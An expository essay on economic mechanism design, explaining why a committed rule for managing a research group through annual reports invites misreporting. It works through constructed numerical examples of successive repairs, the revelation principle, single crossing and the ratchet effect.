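# Why a committed management rule fails when an agent can misreport progress over repeated years

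## The setting: managing by annual reports

In a principal-agent problem, the principal sets a rule and makes decisions that depend on information only the agent has. The agent reports on that information but wants something different from the principal. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave the example of a planned economy, where each factory knows how much it could produce and the central planner does not. The factories have reason to hide part of their capacity so that they are given easier targets. Arrow added that a similar problem occurs inside any firm that leaves decisions to its divisions.

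Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies which rule a principal should set, given that the agent will respond to it in its own interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which people send messages, which may be false, and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. In 1972 he added the question of whether people have any reason to send true messages.

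### The company and its research group

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, extend this question to a relationship that lasts for years. In their example, a company sets up an internal research group to develop technology for a product it will launch in five years. More progress makes the product more likely to succeed, but research is hard to monitor, so the company manages the group through annual reports. In each report, the group rates its progress over the past year as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and requests an intern, a full-time employee, or no staff. The company uses this report, and possibly earlier ones, to set the group's pay and headcount for the current year. After the launch, it may also pay a bonus that depends on how well the product does.

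The company wants progress at a reasonable cost. In the example, the group's members want the largest total compensation they can get over the whole period and do not care about the product for its own sake.

The state is the true situation in a given year, which the agent sees and the principal does not. Here, it is how the research has gone and what staff the group needs. The report is the group's account of the state, true or false. The company's decisions influence later states. If it grants an extra researcher in year two, good progress in year three becomes more likely. The five years therefore cannot be treated as five separate one-year problems. A single report can affect this year's pay, next year's research and, if the company looks back at old reports, how it treats every later report.

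A committed rule fixes the principal's decision for every possible series of reports. The principal announces the rule in advance and always follows it. The rule may involve chance, such as approving a new post with probability one-half. A reporting strategy is the agent's full plan for what to report each year, given the true states and everything that has happened so far.

There are many such plans. Suppose that progress is the only entry in the report and that the company's rule involves no chance. The true record of progress can take two forms after one year, four after two years and 32 after five, so there are 62 situations over the five years in which the group has to decide what to write. With two possible reports in each, it has 2^62 plans to choose from, more than four quintillion, including complete honesty. The group only has to find one that leaves it better off than honesty would,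 which doesn't require searching through them all.

When the company announces its rule, neither side knows how the research will go. The group finds out year by year while the rule is in force. Rasmusen (2003), in *Mechanism Design*, calls this moral hazard with hidden knowledge, in which the two sides are equally well informed when they make the contract and the agent later learns more than the principal. The principal's main concern is then to give the agent a reason to disclose what it has learned.

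### The company moves first

Game theorists call a game of this form a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a course of action, and the other, the follower, chooses a reply. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) stresses that the leader cannot go back on the commitment and that the follower must know what it is before moving. A small game from the same article shows what the leader can gain by committing. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

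| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same moment, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out, so he picks Left, and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player's best reply is Right, and the row player gets 2. Merely announcing Down would achieve nothing, because he would expect her to switch to Up, which would give her more. She can do even better by committing to choose Down with probability slightly above one half and Up otherwise. Right is still his best reply, and her average payoff is close to 2.5.

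In the research example, the company is the leader, the committed rule is its move, and the group's reporting strategy is the reply. This is why Zhang and Conitzer describe their main result as a method for computing Stackelberg equilibria in a special class of games. The group responds to the whole rule rather than to each year's clause separately, so a report that costs it some pay in year two is worth sending if it brings in more than that by year five.

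Commitment binds only the leader. In the small game, she gains from it because she chooses the move whose best reply suits her. If she committed to Up, her payoff would fall back to 1. A company that picks a rule without working out the group's reply gets no such benefit from keeping it, and has told the group exactly what each false report will earn.

### Misreporting and its neighbours

Misreporting here means that the agent makes a false statement about a state it knows. The agent over-reports by claiming more progress than there is, and under-reports by claiming less. Three other things can disappoint a company in much the same way and are easy to confuse with misreporting.

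Zhang and Conitzer's model leaves out hidden effort. The state changes with chance and with the company's decisions, and the group chooses only its reports. Arrow separates hidden action, such as effort, from hidden information. His standard example of hidden action is the physician, whose diligence the patient cannot check. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, draws the same distinction in terms of obedience and honesty. Researchers who spend half the week on private projects and then truthfully report unsatisfactory progress have shirked without misreporting.

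Managers can also move real results from one year to another. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, distinguishes this from changing only the accounts, as when a manager makes the books look better by putting off writing down a worthless asset. A limited-time discount in the last weeks of the year, for example, brings forward purchases that customers would otherwise have made the next year. The books record these sales correctly, but the firm earns less on each, and customers may come to expect the discount. Among firms that had narrowly avoided reporting a loss, Roychowdhury found patterns consistent with such discounts, with overproduction, and with cuts to research, advertising and other discretionary spending. Executives say they prefer these methods to changing the accounts, and one reason Roychowdhury gives is that auditors and regulators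 are more likely to question an accounting estimate than a decision about prices. Stricter checks on a company's reports may therefore make the reports more accurate but lead managers to make worse decisions.

Honest error is different again, because the person reporting believes the report. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort the causes of failed forecasts into honest mistakes, deliberate misrepresentation and bad luck. For honest mistakes, they cite an experiment that asked psychology students, late in the academic year, for realistic predictions of when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted.

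Real status reports tend to mix error with deliberate slant. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) calls a project manager's misjudgement of the work's status "error" and the slant the manager then adds "bias". In that model, the gap between true and reported status depends heavily on the bias. According to a research finding quoted in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, software project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

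Honest error and deliberate misreporting need different remedies. Better incentives do little to correct a manager who sincerely believes the wrong number. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend basing forecasts on the record of similar past projects to reduce honest error, and they reserve transparency, accountability and better-aligned incentives for deliberate misrepresentation. The theory of committed rules excludes honest error by assuming that the agent sees the state perfectly, so the agent misreports only when it benefits from doing so.

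### Truthful rules and the revelation principle

A rule is truthful, or "incentive compatible" in the literature, if no reporting strategy earns the agent more than honesty does. Earnings are totaled over all the years and averaged over the ways the work might turn out. The definition covers every strategy, including those that give up something now to collect more later.

A rule that relies on honest reports can look fair and still reward lying. Myerson illustrates this with a mediator who helps a seller and a buyer trade a single object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows only his or her own value, and all four combinations are equally likely. The mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer reports the higher one, proposes a price halfway between the two. Suppose the seller values the object at $0 and the buyer is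 honest. If the seller tells the truth, he sells at $10 half the time and at $50 the other half, for an average profit of $30. If he claims a value of $80, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but gets $90 from the $100 buyer, for an average of $45.

Myerson then changes the plan so that the seller no longer gains by lying. When a $0 seller meets a $20 buyer, the mediator now proposes a trade with a probability of only five in six, at a price of $20. When an $80 seller meets a $100 buyer, the probability is the same and the price is $80. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. But in one meeting out of twelve, the mediator turns down a trade that would have created value.

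By the revelation principle, if a rule produces some outcome with a lying agent, a truthful rule can produce the same outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sketches a proof for a single round of messages, and it carries over to the research group. Suppose the group has found its best reporting strategy against a given rule. The company then announces a new rule with that strategy built in. Each year the group reports a state, and the company works out what the group would have reported under the old rule, given that state and the record so far. The company then takes the decision that the old rule attached to that report.

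If the group reports honestly under the new rule, every decision is the same as before. If it lies, the decisions are those that some other reporting strategy would have produced under the old rule. The group could have used that strategy then, and it would have earned no more than with the one it chose, so lying under the new rule can't beat honesty. Myerson argues that nobody gains by lying to himself, which applies here because the company does the group's lying for it under the new rule.

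Replacing a rule with its matching truthful rule may be worth little to the company. Suppose the company pays more after a report of satisfactory progress and does nothing else with the reports. The group's best strategy is to report satisfactory progress every year. The matching truthful rule pays the higher amount whatever the group reports. The group is then paid the same whether it lies or tells the truth, and the theory assumes that an indifferent agent tells the truth. The company spends exactly what it spent before, and it receives accurate reports only as long as it makes no use of them.

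So the principle means that, for any rule, some truthful rule produces the same outcome, which may be a bad one. The original rule need not be truthful. A company looking for the best rule can consider only truthful ones, since one of them will match the best outcome that any rule achieves.

The principle also has conditions. Zhang and Conitzer apply it over several years, but they assume that the agent can freely claim to be in any state. If the principal can rule out some false claims, or if lying itself makes the agent worse off, the principle holds only in certain cases. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, proves a version for agents who also take hidden actions, under stated conditions, and warns that reporting the agent's current information is not equivalent to reporting its complete private history. The standard form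 also requires the principal to commit for the long term, and *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) develops a replacement for principals who can commit only one period at a time.

The company in the example meets the standard conditions. It announces its rule and follows it in all five years, and the group may report whatever it likes. The rule seems sensible, since it gives more pay after good news and more staff after bad news, so the puzzle is why it still fails the company.

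## How the group exploits the rule, and why each repair invites another misreport

The company in Zhang and Conitzer's example begins with what they call a natural strategy. It raises the group's pay when the group reports satisfactory progress and lowers it when the group reports unsatisfactory progress. It lets the group hire only in the second case, when extra staff seem necessary. If the reports were true, this would reward good work and send help where the work was going badly.

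Since the group cares only about its compensation, it reports satisfactory progress every year, whatever has happened, and its pay rises as far as the rule allows. When the research is in trouble, nobody new arrives to help, and the company pays more for a product that is less likely to succeed.

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, point out that the problem requires both a conflict of aims and private information. If the company could see the research, it would tie pay and hiring to what it saw. If the group shared the company's aims, it would have no reason to mislead the company.

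### Zhang and Conitzer's chain of repairs

A repair is a clause that the company adds to an existing rule to stop one kind of misreporting it has observed, without redesigning the rest. In the example, the company can't easily improve its information, so its first repair changes the group's incentives by promising a large bonus if the product succeeds. A group that is behind now loses something by claiming satisfactory progress, because it gives up the staff who would make the bonus more likely.

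The same promise gives a group that is doing well a reason to report that it is doing badly. In the example, more staff always means more progress, which improves the group's chance of the bonus. The company pays the new people's salaries, so the group has no reason to turn them down. Although it over-reported its progress under the first rule, it may now under-report to get more staff.

Zhang and Conitzer list several further repairs. After an unsatisfactory report, the company could give the group an intern instead of a full-time employee, and let the group keep the intern as an employee if the next report is better. It could allow interns every year but never full-time employees. It could temporarily lower the group's pay when somebody joins, and adjust it later as reported progress improves.

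They think all of these repairs make intuitive sense and do not argue that each must fail, but they say it is still unclear which combination is best, how large the pay cuts and hiring limits should be, or whether a quite different rule would beat them all. They therefore compute the best rule with an algorithm instead of guessing at clauses. The story has no figures, so it doesn't show exactly when lying starts to benefit the group or how much each repair costs the company.

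### A constructed example with numbers

The following example is constructed. Its numbers are hypothetical and describe no real company.

Each year for five years, the group is either "on schedule" or "behind", with equal probability and independently of other years. If it reports "on schedule", it gets a raise of 10 for that year. If it reports "behind", it gets one extra researcher, who stays until the launch at the end of year 5 and costs the company 30 a year. Without extra researchers, the product has a 30% chance of success. Each year that a researcher works adds 2.5 percentage points to that chance if the group was behind when it hired them, and 1 point if it was on schedule. Success is worth 2,000 to the company. The group cares only about the money it receives.

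For the company, a year of a researcher's work is worth 50 if the group was behind and 20 if it was on schedule. The cost is 30 either way, so the company gains 20 from each researcher-year in the first case and loses 10 in the second. It therefore wants to hire only when the group is behind.

Suppose first that the group is honest. A researcher hired in year 1 works for five years, one hired in year 2 works for four, and so on, so a group that is behind every year gets 15 researcher-years. On average the group is behind half the time, so the company can expect 7.5 researcher-years and a gain of 150 from them. It also expects to pay 25 in raises, which leaves it 125 better off than with no scheme.

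But the group does better by reporting "on schedule" every year. It collects 50 instead of the 25 it could expect from reporting honestly. The company hires nobody, learns nothing and loses 50.

Each repair below is a new rule that the company announces before the first year of a new project and keeps for all five years.

### Repair 1: a bonus for success

Let S be a bonus that the company pays the group if the product succeeds. When the group reports "behind", it gives up a raise of 10 and gets a researcher for the rest of the project. It therefore pays 2 per researcher-year if it reports "behind" in year 1, when five years remain, and 10 if it does so in year 5, when only one remains.

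A researcher-year is worth 2.5% of S to the group if the group is behind, and 1% of S if it is on schedule. The group does best by reporting honestly when the price lies between those two amounts, because it then wants the researcher if it is behind and prefers the raise if it is on schedule. In year 1 the price is 2, so S has to be at least 80 (2.5% of 80 is 2) and at most 200 (1% of 200 is 2). If S is lower, a group that is behind will over-report its progress, and if S is higher, a group that is on schedule will claim to be behind.

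The table gives the range for each year. Its last two columns are for the second repair, in which interns replace researchers.

| Year | Price of a researcher-year | Honest if S is between | Reply at S = 300 | With interns, honest if S is between | Reply at S = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 and 200 | pads | 160 and 400 | honest |
| 2 | 2.5 | 100 and 250 | pads | 200 and 500 | honest |
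| 3 | 3.3 | 133 and 333 | honest | 267 and 667 | honest |
| 4 | 5 | 200 and 500 | honest | 400 and 1,000 | over-reports |
| 5 | 10 | 400 and 1,000 | over-reports | 800 and 2,000 | over-reports |

No single S works in every year, because year 5 needs at least 400 and year 1 allows at most 200. The price rises fivefold over the project, while a researcher is worth only two and a half times as much to a group that is behind as to one that is on schedule. If the launch were two years away, the price would only double, and any bonus between 400 and 500 would make both reports honest. However, the bonus would cost the company more than it would gain from honest reports.

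Suppose the company has seen the group over-report and chooses S = 300, which is enough to stop over-reporting in four of the five years. The group now pads its needs in years 1 and 2, tells the truth in years 3 and 4, and over-reports in year 5. The chance of success rises from 30% to 52%, which is worth 440 to the company, but the company pays 345 for researchers, 20 in raises and, on average, 156 in bonus. It loses 81, more than the 50 it lost before the repair.

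Lying accounts for only part of this loss. Even an honest group would collect about 146 in bonus on average, much of it for the 30% chance that existed anyway, and the company would lose 21. The false reports cost the company the other 60 but earn the group less than 5. A lie can gain the group so little and still lose the company so much because the group compares a raise with its small share of success and ignores the researchers' salaries.

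A smaller bonus would have been better for the company. With a bonus of about 134, the group reports honestly in the first three years and over-reports in the last two, and the company gains about 25. So a bonus can be worth paying even if it doesn't stop all the misreporting. But to find this amount, the company has to work out how the group would respond in all five years, and a manager who considers only the lie in last year's report won't do that.

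### Repairs 2 and 3: interns, and interns who can stay

After the project with S = 300, the company notices that the group asked for people it did not need. It keeps the bonus but now sends an intern when the group reports "behind". An intern stays until the launch, has half the effect of a researcher and, we assume, costs half as much. The group gives up the same raise for half the help, so every bound on S doubles.

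Padding stops because a bonus of 300 now falls inside the honest range in years 1 and 2. In year 4 the bonus falls below the range, so the group now over-reports in year 4 as well as year 5. The group lies in two years instead of three, but the company loses 87.5, slightly more than before. The company avoids some wasteful hires, but its useful hires are also smaller, and it still pays the bonus.

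The company might then try the return offer from Zhang and Conitzer's list. If the group reports "behind" one year and "on schedule" the next, the intern becomes a full researcher, with a researcher's effect and salary, until the launch. Otherwise the intern stays an intern. This seems to reward a group that used its help well. What the group gets for a report now also depends on its report from the year before.

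A group that is on schedule in both of the first two years earns two raises, worth 20 in total, if it reports honestly. If it reports "behind" and then "on schedule", it gives up the first raise and keeps the second, worth 10. The intern adds half a point to the chance of success in year 1 and then, as a researcher, one point in each of the next four years. Those 4.5 points are worth 13.5 in expected bonus, for a total of 23.5. Without the return offer, the same lie would have earned only 17.5, so the group would have told the truth.

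A group that is behind in both years can gain from the same pair of reports, "behind" and then "on schedule." If it truthfully reports "behind" again in year 2, it gets a second intern. If it claims to be on schedule, it gets the first intern promoted, which adds just as much to the chance of success, and also a raise of 10. It loses the chance to have a second intern promoted later, but that is worth only about 7.

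Working backward from year 5 gives the group's full best reply. In year 1, it reports "behind" whatever the truth. In year 2, it reports "on schedule" unless it was on schedule in year 1 and has since fallen behind. The company loses about 87, and its files will show a poor first year followed by a recovery in three projects out of four, when honest reports would show this in one out of four. A manager reading those files could easily conclude that the return offer is very effective.

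Allowing one intern every year, whatever the group reports, ends the padding because the group no longer has to ask. But the progress report then affects only pay, so the group goes back to reporting "on schedule" every time. With no success bonus, the company would gain 37.5 from the interns and lose 50 on the raises. It would do better to drop the raises and stop asking for reports.

### A repair that works

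The first repair caused trouble because its flat raise of 10 made a researcher-year cheap early in the project and expensive late in it. The company can remove the difference by shrinking the raise as the launch approaches. Suppose it pays 10 for a report of "on schedule" in year 1, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the following years, and a report of "behind" brings a full researcher again. The group now gives up 2 for each researcher-year in every year, and the honest range for S is 80 to 200 in all five years.

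With S = 100, a researcher-year is worth 2.5 to a group that is behind and 1 to a group on schedule, and the price of 2 lies between them. In year 1, a group that is behind would gain 12.5 in expected bonus from help or 10 from a raise, so it asks for help. A group on schedule would gain 5 from help or 10 from a raise, so it takes the raise. In year 5 all these amounts are a fifth as large, so the choices are the same.

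The company gains 150 from the researchers, as it would with any honest group. It pays 15 in raises and about 49 in bonus, on average, and keeps about 86. That is less than the 125 it hoped for under the first rule, when it assumed the reports were true, but well above the roughly 25 it keeps with the best single bonus and a fixed yearly raise of 10.

The pay cut in Zhang and Conitzer's list also raises what the group gives up by asking for help. If the company returns to the flat raise of 10, full researchers and a bonus of 300, but cuts the group's pay by 5 in any year when it hires, a request for help costs the group 15 instead of 10. That is just enough to stop the padding in years 1 and 2, and the group stays honest in years 3 and 4. It misreports only in year 5, because one researcher for one year is worth less than 15 to anybody in the group. The company's loss falls from 81 to 22.5,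 and it would fall further if the cut were larger for hires who stay longer.

### Why a workable price exists

In any one year, let the extra researcher be worth B to the group if it is behind and G if it is on schedule, and let the raise be R. A group that is behind will admit it if B is at least R, and a group that is on schedule will say so if R is at least G. A raise can satisfy both conditions only if B is at least G, meaning that the extra researcher must be worth at least as much to the group when it is behind as when it is on schedule.

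Economists call this the single-crossing condition, or the Spence-Mirrlees condition. In the lecture slides *Adverse Selection*, a buyer of a higher "type" will always pay more for an extra unit of the good. Here, a group that is behind is the higher type, and staff are the good.

Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, uses a model with payments in which the state and the decision can both vary continuously. Adding the honesty conditions for two possible states cancels the payments and leaves a comparison of how much the decision is worth in each state. From this, Yoon shows that under single crossing, honest reports in the final period require that the decision never fall as the reported state rises, and that the payments follow a formula that the decisions determine, apart from a constant.

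Single crossing is restrictive but useful. *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings* (2023) observes that settings with single crossing are exactly those in which every rule that moves in the right direction can be made truthful by some set of payments. With single crossing, the company therefore needs to find the right payments, which might not exist otherwise.

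In the constructed example, the falling raises keep the group honest for any bonus S from 80 to 200 because a researcher adds 2.5 points in one state and 1 point in the other. If a researcher added 2.5 points in both, only S = 80 would work, and the group would be indifferent between its two reports every year. Any error in the company's estimate would then lead the group to always ask for staff or never ask. If newcomers were more useful to a group that was on schedule, perhaps because a group in trouble has no time to train them, no bonus would keep the group honest.

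The researcher's value to the group, not to the company, has to differ between the two states. Under the first rule, a researcher was always worth more to the company when the group was behind, but was worth nothing to the group in either state, so no raise above zero could have produced honest reports. The success bonus gives the group a share of the company's interest, which creates the difference in value that the price relies on. Zhang and Conitzer's company was right to add a bonus, but it left the rest of the rule unchanged.

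### Could the company just shrink the stakes?

One objection is that these payments are larger than they need to be. The falling raises and the bonus of 100 work because of their proportions, so the company could divide every payment by 100. With raises falling from 0.10 to 0.02 and a bonus of 1, honesty would still be the group's best strategy, and the company would keep about 149 instead of 86.

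The objection is correct within the example, but the example leaves out effort. A raise usually has to reward effort as well as separate true reports from false ones. Few people will work harder for a raise of 0.10, and a raise large enough to make a year of hard work worthwhile also makes lying worthwhile.

Suppose now that the group also chooses how hard to work. A year on schedule adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, and the group will work hard only if a good year leaves it at least 10 better off than a bad one. It gets the raise and 5% of S in a good year, and the help in a bad one. But a group that is behind admits it only if the help is worth at least as much as the raise, so the advantage of a good year is at most 5% of S. For that to reach 10, S must be at least 200. If S is lower, a group that reports honestly won't work hard.

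Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study the same tension in a model of effort. If an agent can manipulate a performance measure and wastes resources in doing so, the best incentives balance that waste against the motivation to do real work. Sometimes it is best not to tie pay to the measure at all. They assume that people do some work without being paid by results, and they consider a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without care, her best contract is a fixed fee, because any reward for punctuality would draw the contractor's attention away from the rest of the work.

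A company whose researchers would work just as hard on a fixed salary should therefore take the objection seriously. Even in such a company, though, very small payments do little to discourage misreporting. At one hundredth of the original payments, a group that is on schedule in year 5 loses only 0.01 by overstating its needs, and a manager who likes having a larger team would readily accept that loss.

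### The general argument about repairs

The example suggests an argument that does not depend on the example's numbers. Because the agent responds to the whole rule, it judges each report by its consequences in both the current year and later years.

A repair usually changes more of those consequences than its author has in mind. The success bonus was a single clause, but it changed the value of all ten combinations of state and year, because every hire in every year affects the chance of success. Replacing researchers with interns halved the value of help in all of them. The return offer made the value of a year 1 report depend on what the group planned to write in year 2.

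Honest reporting has to be the group's most profitable choice in every one of those combinations. The company sizes a repair to the misreport it has seen, which fixes the condition that was failing but does not protect the conditions that already held. If one of those held only narrowly, or if the repair weakens it substantially, a new misreport becomes profitable in another combination. The bonus of 300 stopped over-reporting in years 1 and 2 but made padding more profitable than honesty.

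Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that incentive problems involving effort "must be analyzed in totality". Their example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that a reward for teaching basic skills, though an apparent improvement when considered alone, would lead teachers to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. The right reward for one activity depends on what else the agent could be doing, just as the right raise for one report depends on what the agent would get for making the other.

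Some clauses affect only the year they apply to. In the constructed example, the company could lower only the year 5 raise without changing anything in years 1 to 4, because the years are independent and that raise depends only on the year 5 report. The falling raises rely on this separation between years, which is easily lost. In Zhang and Conitzer's setting, staff hired in one year make good progress more likely in the next, so a larger raise for good progress in year 3 also makes it more attractive to ask for staff in year 2. Yoon's condition for honesty in the first of two periods likewise includes the decisions of both periods, because the first report influences both.

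The argument establishes that stopping the misreport a company has seen is no evidence that the rule as a whole has improved. It does not prove that every repair must fail or that a chain of repairs never ends. A repair can leave enough slack in the other conditions that they still hold, and a company that checks all of them can get the rule right in one step. When a repair does invite new misreports, they may cost less than the old ones.

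A job-training program in the United States went through a long series of such exploits and repairs. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, followed the performance measures that the Department of Labor used for more than 620 local training centers. The department judged a center by how many trainees had jobs on the day the center closed their cases. Under an earlier program, centers could choose that day freely, and some kept unsuccessful trainees' cases open for two or three years after last contact. The department then required centers to close any case after 90 days without services.

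The centers then closed the case of an employed trainee at once, and waited up to 90 days for the others to find work. Courty and Marschke estimate that reporting on the last day of training would have lowered measured employment rates by an average of 20 percent. In 1990 the department moved the measurement to three months after the case closed. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered a survey question about this change said their staff had begun to keep track of trainees until the new date. Some centers offered childcare, transportation or clothing allowances in the meantime, and all of them said they stopped contacting the trainee once the three months were over.

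Courty and Marschke nevertheless regard the successive changes as improvements. Each made the measure harder to manipulate, and a 1998 law lengthened the follow-up to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training. They concede that politics or chance could explain some of the changes, but they think the department was learning from experience. They also doubt that it could have learned the same lessons in advance, because local managers knew better than the designers how the measures could be manipulated.

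That is a real advantage of repairing a rule step by step, but it depends on being free to revise the rule. The department revised its rule over almost two decades. A company that has committed to one rule until the launch can apply what it learns only to the next project.

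## What commitment solves and what it does not

A company that stays free to revise its rule can use what it learns, but its research group knows this. If good results this year bring a harder target next year, the group may hold back its performance or its reports of it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) quotes a worker from a 1931 book on output restriction whose only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

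The ratchet effect can arise in two ways. The principal may be unable to promise to ignore what it learns, so the agent hides good results. Or the principal may announce how it will revise the target and keep its word, but the agent may still hold back because the formula makes that profitable. A binding promise helps only in the first case.

### A principal that cannot promise to ignore what it learns

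*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner who deals with one firm for two years. The firm has either high or low productivity, which stays the same in both years. The firm knows which it has, but the planner knows only the odds. At the start of each year, the planner announces a bonus per unit of output and a fixed payment or fee, and the firm decides how much to produce. The planner cannot set the terms for year 2 in advance. The firm's output takes the place of a report, because the planner can infer productivity from it.

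Suppose, using the cost function in their worked example, that making y units costs a less productive firm y²/2 and a more productive firm y²/4, and that a planner who knew the firm's productivity would pay 10 per unit. The less productive firm then makes 10 units, earns 100 and spends 50. The more productive firm makes 20 units, earns 200 and spends 100. In the model, money left with the firm has a social cost, so the informed planner would charge the less productive firm a fee of 50 and the more productive firm a fee of 100, leaving neither with any profit.

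In year 1 the planner doesn't know which firm this is. A fee of 100 would drive a less productive firm away, so suppose the planner charges 50 and pays 10 per unit. In year 2 the planner sets the fee according to what year 1 revealed. If the planner takes an output of 20 as proof of high productivity and an output of 10 as proof of low productivity, the more productive firm faces this choice:

| Output in year 1 | Surplus in year 1 | Surplus in year 2 | Total |
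|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 units | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The more productive firm therefore makes 10 units, as a less productive firm would. The less productive firm keeps no surplus in year 2 whatever the planner believes, so it chooses its best output for year 1.

A planner who expects a more productive firm to copy a less productive one will not take low output as proof of low productivity. If both types of firm always make 10 units, the planner can't tell them apart by output and enters year 2 with the original odds. The planner then pays less than 10 per unit, because a lower rate reduces the surplus that a more productive firm can keep. If copying still brings that firm at least 25 in year 2, it always copies. If not, Freixas and colleagues show that it randomizes, revealing its productivity just often enough to make copying and revealing worth the same.

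The planner can get the firm to reveal its type by paying more per unit in year 1, because a productive firm then loses more money if it produces as little as a less productive one. In this example the rate would have to be at least 14.1, well above the 10 that an informed planner would pay. In some cases the planner does better to offer year 1 terms that a less productive firm will refuse, just to find out which type it is dealing with.

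Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, allow the firm's efficiency to lie anywhere in a range, and prove that no first-year scheme can then make every firm reveal its efficiency. Suppose one did. The regulator (the principal) would know each firm's efficiency at the start of year 2 and leave it no surplus. But a firm could imitate one that is very slightly less efficient. Because the firm's original choice was its best for year 1, a small departure barely reduces its profit that year, and halving the departure cuts the loss to about a quarter. In year 2 the regulator mistakes the firm for the less efficient one, and the firm keeps a surplus proportional to the difference in efficiency between them. If that difference is small enough, the gain exceeds the loss.

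The regulator might try to prevent this by paying more for good results in year 1. But a less efficient firm could then imitate a more efficient one, collect the higher pay and quit before year 2. Any payment large enough to stop firms from understating their efficiency would attract firms that overstate it, so some firms with different efficiency levels must behave alike. Laffont and Tirole find that when the regulator is already fairly sure of the firm's efficiency, the best scheme makes firms behave alike across almost the whole range of efficiency levels.

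Commitment removes this problem. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator who can commit offers the same scheme in both years, and the ratchet effect disappears. In the example, a planner who fixed the fee at 50 for both years would get 20 units a year from a productive firm. By year 2 the planner would know that the firm could pay 100 but would have promised not to ask for it, giving up the higher fee in exchange for the information.

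Laffont and Tirole also summarize earlier work on a firm whose efficiency is drawn afresh each period. A committed regulator can then avoid all inefficiency after the first period, because when the firm signs the contract, it knows no more than the regulator about its efficiency in later periods.

A principal never loses by being able to commit, since it can always promise to do what it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues nevertheless observe that planners rarely commit. They suggest this is because a successor may not feel bound by the promise, detailed plans for many firms are expensive to draw up, and the planner may later learn things that no formula accounted for.

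Concealment is also common in ordinary workplaces. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive. A research group that only has to file reports can hide its progress more easily than the firm in these models, because it does not have to give up any real output.

### A formula that is announced and kept

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) assumes that targets are revised by a known formula. The enterprise then weighs a higher reward now against more ambitious targets later. A simple version of the model shows how much of the reward is left after accounting for those later targets.

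The agent earns a bonus of b for each unit of output above the target and loses b for each unit below it. Each year the principal raises the next target by a share k of any excess or lowers it by the same share of any shortfall. Suppose the agent produces one extra unit this year and leaves its later output unchanged. It earns b now, but next year's target is higher by k, which costs the agent bk. Next year's excess is therefore smaller by k, so the target in the year after is higher by only k(1−k). The increase after that is k(1−k)², and so on.

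If the interest rate is r, the first of these losses is worth bk/(1+r) today, and each later one is (1−k)/(1+r) times the one before. With no end date they add up to bk/(r+k). The extra unit is therefore worth

b − bk/(r+k) = b·r/(r+k).

If the principal adds half of each excess to the target (k = 1/2) and the interest rate is 10%, the agent keeps one-sixth of the advertised bonus. An agent who would accept an effort cost of up to 10 to produce another unit under a fixed target will now accept no more than 1.67. If the principal adds a tenth of each excess instead, the agent keeps half of the bonus, or none of it if the interest rate is zero.

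A project with an end date has a different pattern, because results in the last year raise no later target. Over five years, with k at one-half and no discounting, an extra unit is worth the following shares of b:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of an extra unit | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A unit of progress is worth sixteen times as much in year 5 as in year 1, so an agent who can choose when to report progress will delay reporting it. Suppose the research group makes 12 units of progress every year, the first target is 10, and b is 10. The company can check total progress at the launch but not when it happened, so the group can shift reported progress between years but can't inflate the total.

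| Year | Target if honest | Honest report | Bonus | Target if saving | Report if saving | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 11.75 | 12 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.875 | 12 | 1.25 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | | 60 | 38.75 | | 60 | 100 |

The company sees four years of results exactly on target and then a breakthrough. The company has kept every promise it made, and the group has earned more than two and a half times what it would have earned by reporting honestly. The group could earn even more by reporting below target in the early years, because each shortfall lowers later targets.

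The company could remove this reward without giving up the formula. If it pays 30 per unit in year 1, then 25, 20, 15 and 10 in the following years, an extra unit is worth 10 in every year after subtracting the pay lost to higher later targets. The group then gains nothing by moving progress between years. But it also earns exactly what it would under a flat rate of 10 and a target fixed at 10 for all five years, so revising the target no longer accomplishes anything.

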